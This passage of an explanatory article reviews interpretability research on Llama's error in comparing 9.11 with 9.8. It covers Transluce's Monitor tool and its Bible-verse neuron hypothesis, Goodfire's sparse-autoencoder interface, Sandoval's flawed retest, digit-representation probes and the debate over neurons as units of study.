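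Tests for people usually avoid this problem. The University of Melbourne's *Using Decimal Comparison Tests* describes a 30-pair test that diagnoses misconceptions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A pupil who follows a false rule does well on some pairs and badly on others. Starling-Alves and Wilkey (2026) balanced their pairs in a similar way in *Congruency and distance effects vary across simultaneous and sequential … tasks*, a study of how students choose the larger of two numbers. Comparing the separate digits gave the right answer for half of their 40 decimal pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They also showed each pair in both orders. Meng and colleagues balanced the order of the numbers but not their form.

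Two changes to the questions would distinguish between the explanations. The simpler one is to keep the same pairs but ask which number is smaller, so the longer number is always correct. The other is to add pairs in which the longer number is larger, such as 9.1 and 9.12. The table shows the answer each way of responding would give.

| Question | Compares decimals (correct) | Reads dates or verses | Always picks the shorter number |
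|---|---|---|---|
| Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11? | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| Which is smaller, 9.8 or 9.11? | 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Which is bigger, 9.1 or 9.12? | 9.12 | 9.12 | 9.1 |

The original experiment used only the first kind of question, where comparing decimals and picking the shorter number give the same answer. On the second kind, accuracy should rise again if switching off the Bible-verse neurons restores the decimal reading, but fall if it only makes Llama less likely to pick the longer number. Llama should do well on the third kind before any neurons are switched off, whether it reads the numbers as decimals or as verses, so a drop in accuracy afterwards would suggest that the intervention had created a preference for shorter numbers.

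Meng and colleagues also report that Llama's accuracy without any intervention is 100% when both numbers have only one digit after the point, as in 9.8 and 9.6. This fits their hypothesis, because the order of such numbers is the same whether they are read as decimals, dates or verses. It also fits the simpler idea that Llama treats the digits after the point as a whole number.

The write-up doesn't report accuracy on these pairs after the intervention. That figure would show whether switching off the neurons damages comparisons that Llama normally gets right. It would not reveal a preference for shorter numbers, because both numbers in each pair have the same length.

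## Reception and later tests, 2024 to 2026

The Bible-verse explanation reached a wide audience in February 2025 through *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy asked ChatGPT whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. It chose 9.11 and then explained why 9.11 is smaller. On a second try it chose 9.11 again and did not correct itself. Karpathy told viewers that a team had found active neurons in a model that are usually associated with Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

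Karpathy did not name Transluce, but the details match its demonstration. He said he had not read the paper and was passing on what the team had told him, and he called the phenomenon "not fully understood". His retelling changed the finding in two ways. He showed the error in ChatGPT, whereas Meng and colleagues had studied only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the two models may fail for different reasons. He also said the verses distracted the model, which merges the team's main explanation, that Llama reads the numbers as verses, with its alternative about too many active concepts.

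Towards Data Science's *Discover What Every Neuron in the Llama Model Does* introduced Monitor, explained activation, attribution and steering, and praised the tool's potential to make AI more transparent.

One user applied Monitor to counting letters, another well-known weakness of language models. In a comment under Transluce's launch letter, the user describes asking Llama how many rs are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user switched those neurons off, Llama correctly answered two. As in the 9.11 session, suppressing a string's second meaning fixed the answer. The evidence is equally thin, since the user describes only one conversation.

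Dasdan and colleagues used the tool more systematically in their study of 54 moral prompts. They suggest, much like the Bible-verse hypothesis, that incidental wording in a moral question might activate associated neurons, which then change the model's verdict. They present this as something to test, because they observed neurons but did not switch any off. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one life to save five, the first such neuron typically ranked third, compared with ninth for the other prompts. Dasdan and colleagues warn that a high rank does not show that a neuron influences the verdict.

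The first version of that study appeared in June 2026 and used data from Transluce's platform, so Monitor evidently remained usable well after its release. It is unclear whether the hosted version is still running in December 2026, but anyone can set up a copy from the released code.

### Goodfire's preview

On 25 September 2024, four weeks before Transluce's launch, the company Goodfire released a similar chat interface for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of Monitor's model. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the interface, which, like Monitor, showed labelled units inside the model, estimated their effect on a chosen token and let users change them. Its units were SAE features from the residual stream at layer 19 only, whereas Monitor covers the neurons of all 32 layers.

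An SAE reproduces a model's activations imperfectly, and Goodfire's interface left the part its SAE missed unchanged during steering. Monitor steers neurons directly, so it has no such missing part. Goodfire also found that some features were easy to steer while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suspected that the model computed part of the same concept in later layers, which the SAE did not cover. Monitor can change neurons in every layer at once, but this requires changing hundreds of them.

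Goodfire's labels had some advantages. A language model, Claude, wrote them from examples at all levels of activation, whereas Choi and colleagues used only the most extreme ones. Goodfire then tested whether each label distinguished its own feature's example from examples for features with similar labels. Transluce's scoring mostly ignored such closely related contexts. Claude still struggled with many of the most influential features, which were active on punctuation or special tokens. It tended to label the token and miss the contextual information the feature carried. A neuron active at the point in "9.11" could easily get a misleading description in the same way.

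The attribution scores differed too. Monitor uses a token's log-probability, which can rise because a unit promotes that token or because it suppresses the alternatives. Goodfire found this mixture confusing and instead used the token's logit minus the average logit of all tokens. Unlike the log-probability, this measure also does not flatten out when the model is nearly certain of a token.

Both teams found suppression harder than strengthening. Goodfire could usually bring out a behaviour by strengthening one feature, but often had to suppress several features to prevent a behaviour, perhaps because other parts of the model compensate. Monitor's defaults similarly switch off ten times as many neurons as they strengthen. The two releases used different models, so comparing them does not show whether neurons or SAE features work better. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated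 its interface.

### Sandoval's retest

In August 2025, Sandoval studied the 9.11 error in the same model as Transluce. Llama gave 9.11 as the larger number in its official chat format and when the prompt labeled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:". It gave 9.8 when the question was followed by "Answer:". The numbers look equally like Bible references in all three prompts, so that resemblance cannot fully explain the error. The Bible-verse hypothesis would hold only if the format also changed how strongly the verse neurons affect the answer.

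Sandoval then tried to repair the failing question-and-answer prompt by copying activations from the plain one. Copying a whole layer's output produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output worked at layer 10, but not at layer 9 or 11. Copying from the failing prompt to the plain one made the plain one fail. This suggests that attention in layer 10 passes on information about the format that influences the answer, but the experiment does not identify that information. The activations used for the repair also came from a run that led to the right answer, so they might correct the error without removing its cause.

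An attempt to steer eight suspect neurons failed. Sandoval had chosen them, without using their descriptions, because they were more active under the failing prompt than under the working one. Most had nearly the same activation under both prompts, so there was little to correct. The failure is therefore almost no evidence about the Bible-verse neurons. A proper retest would switch off the Bible-verse neurons under all three prompts.

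The study also has serious defects. Sandoval repeated the main tests 1,000 times with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Such runs should all give the same answer, so 1,000 successes amount to one observation, and the reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% is meaningless. The chat format's 95% failure rate in these runs is also odd, since identical runs should all fail or all succeed. For a comparison of several models, Sandoval describes ten runs per model but reports error rates such as 85% and 95%, which ten runs cannot produce.

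The results on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention part, are even harder to accept. Sandoval writes in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads in layer 10, and elsewhere that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough. The second claim supposedly comes from testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.5 million runs, but the paper reports "more than 3,000" trials in total and four to five hours of computing. An appendix also contradicts the main text by presenting the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works.

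The test of other numbers is small but more informative:

| Numbers compared | Plain prompt | Question-and-answer prompt | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Still wrong |

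Sandoval counts four of the five pairs as successes, but Llama made the error on only two, and the repair fixed one of them. Llama got the other three right under both prompts. A model that always treated the digits after the point as a whole number, or always read the numbers as verses, would get all five wrong. One of the three pairs Llama got right, 8.7 and 8.12, has the same form as 9.8 and 9.11 and belongs to Meng and colleagues' test set. The starting accuracy of 55% on that test set may therefore combine pairs that Llama reliably gets right with pairs that it reliably gets wrong.

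Sandoval's pairs also share the main flaw of the 2024 test set, which is that the shorter number is always larger. So the repair might simply have made Llama more likely to pick the shorter number.

### How models represent numbers

Llama might make the error even without the influence of Bible verses. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied Llama 3 8B with probes, simple models trained to read one piece of information from another model's activations. Their probes placed each digit *t* on a circle, at the point (cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)), so that 9 is next to 0. Probes that read numbers digit by digit recovered about 91% of them, while a probe for the whole value recovered less than 1%.

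Levy and Geva then changed the activations for one digit, moving it halfway round its circle. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should make the model treat the number as 325. Llama produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half, so it seems to make at least some use of these digit representations.

This suggests that the 9.11 error might arise because Llama treats the digits after the point as a whole number, as some pupils do. Its tokenizer has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the "11" in 9.11 is the same token as an ordinary eleven. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions for later work. Their account also does not explain why the prompt format matters, or why switching off the Bible-verse neurons helps. The two explanations are compatible, because active concepts such as verses could influence whether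 Llama treats those digits as a decimal or as a whole number.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes this error to tokenization, but its evidence is weaker because it does not examine any model's activations for the error. Part of its argument concerns tokenizers that split numbers irregularly. Llama 3's tokenizer, as described in the survey, splits numbers in a fixed way, so irregular splitting cannot be the cause here.

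A model's activations can also contain the correct comparison when its answer is wrong. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on its activations at the end of the question identified the larger number 95% of the time. Llama also scored 55% in Transluce's experiment, but this is a coincidence because the tasks are different.

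This makes it more plausible that Llama could have the right comparison available and still give the wrong answer, which is one part of the Bible-verse hypothesis. It is not evidence that verses cause the error, because 5.7 × 10² looks nothing like a Bible reference. Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information the probe found. They report perfect accuracy when both numbers are in the same notation, so they probably included few pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, if any. Training a probe on ordinary decimals would show whether Llama's activations rank that pair correctly when its answer is wrong. If they do, something must interfere after the comparison, as the hypothesis implies.

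### Neurons as the unit of study

Monitor also depended on the choice to study neurons instead of SAE features. Arora and colleagues, all at Transluce, tested this choice in a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The team measured this preference, *m*, as the difference between the two verbs' logits. For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 examples and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. On 40 new examples, they then fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and calculated

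faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m(none) is the preference with every neuron fixed at its average. If the full model's preference is 5, the circuit's is 4.8 and the last value is 1, faithfulness is 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should remove the preference.

With the team's improved attribution method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the MLP's outputs, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units.

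The 2024 neuron descriptions helped in a second test, on the chat model that Monitor uses. The model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution, used the descriptions to pick out 23 by hand, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made Llama name the capitals of other states. The "state" group had no effect on the top answer, although its descriptions looked just as relevant.

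They also steered a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions of this kind. The description of its negative side concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most questions, steering this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

These results are more convincing than the 9.11 experiment because the descriptions predicted how the answer would change. Llama could have given many other answers when the team suppressed the Texas group, but it named the capital of another state. In the 9.11 experiment, the right answer was the only plausible alternative to the wrong one.

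Selecting by hand is a weakness, as is choosing a separate steering strength for each group. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better descriptions and a principled way to group neurons. They report that their follow-up, *ADAG: Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs* (2026), largely addresses these limits by automating the process from tracing a circuit to describing it.

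By late 2026, researchers at Goodfire had also turned to neurons. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that followed, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

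Others questioned how far this holds for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A version of Monitor for a larger model would probably have even more neurons to summarise.

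Evidence is also mixed on whether neurons would suit Transluce's plan to search for hidden deception. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by their automated descriptions. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

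None of this work confirms the Bible-verse hypothesis. Neurons can be good units for studying a model even if the description of a particular neuron is misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's 2024 description covers only what activates it and does not mention John. Examining what the Bible-verse neurons add to the output could show whether their descriptions also miss a role.
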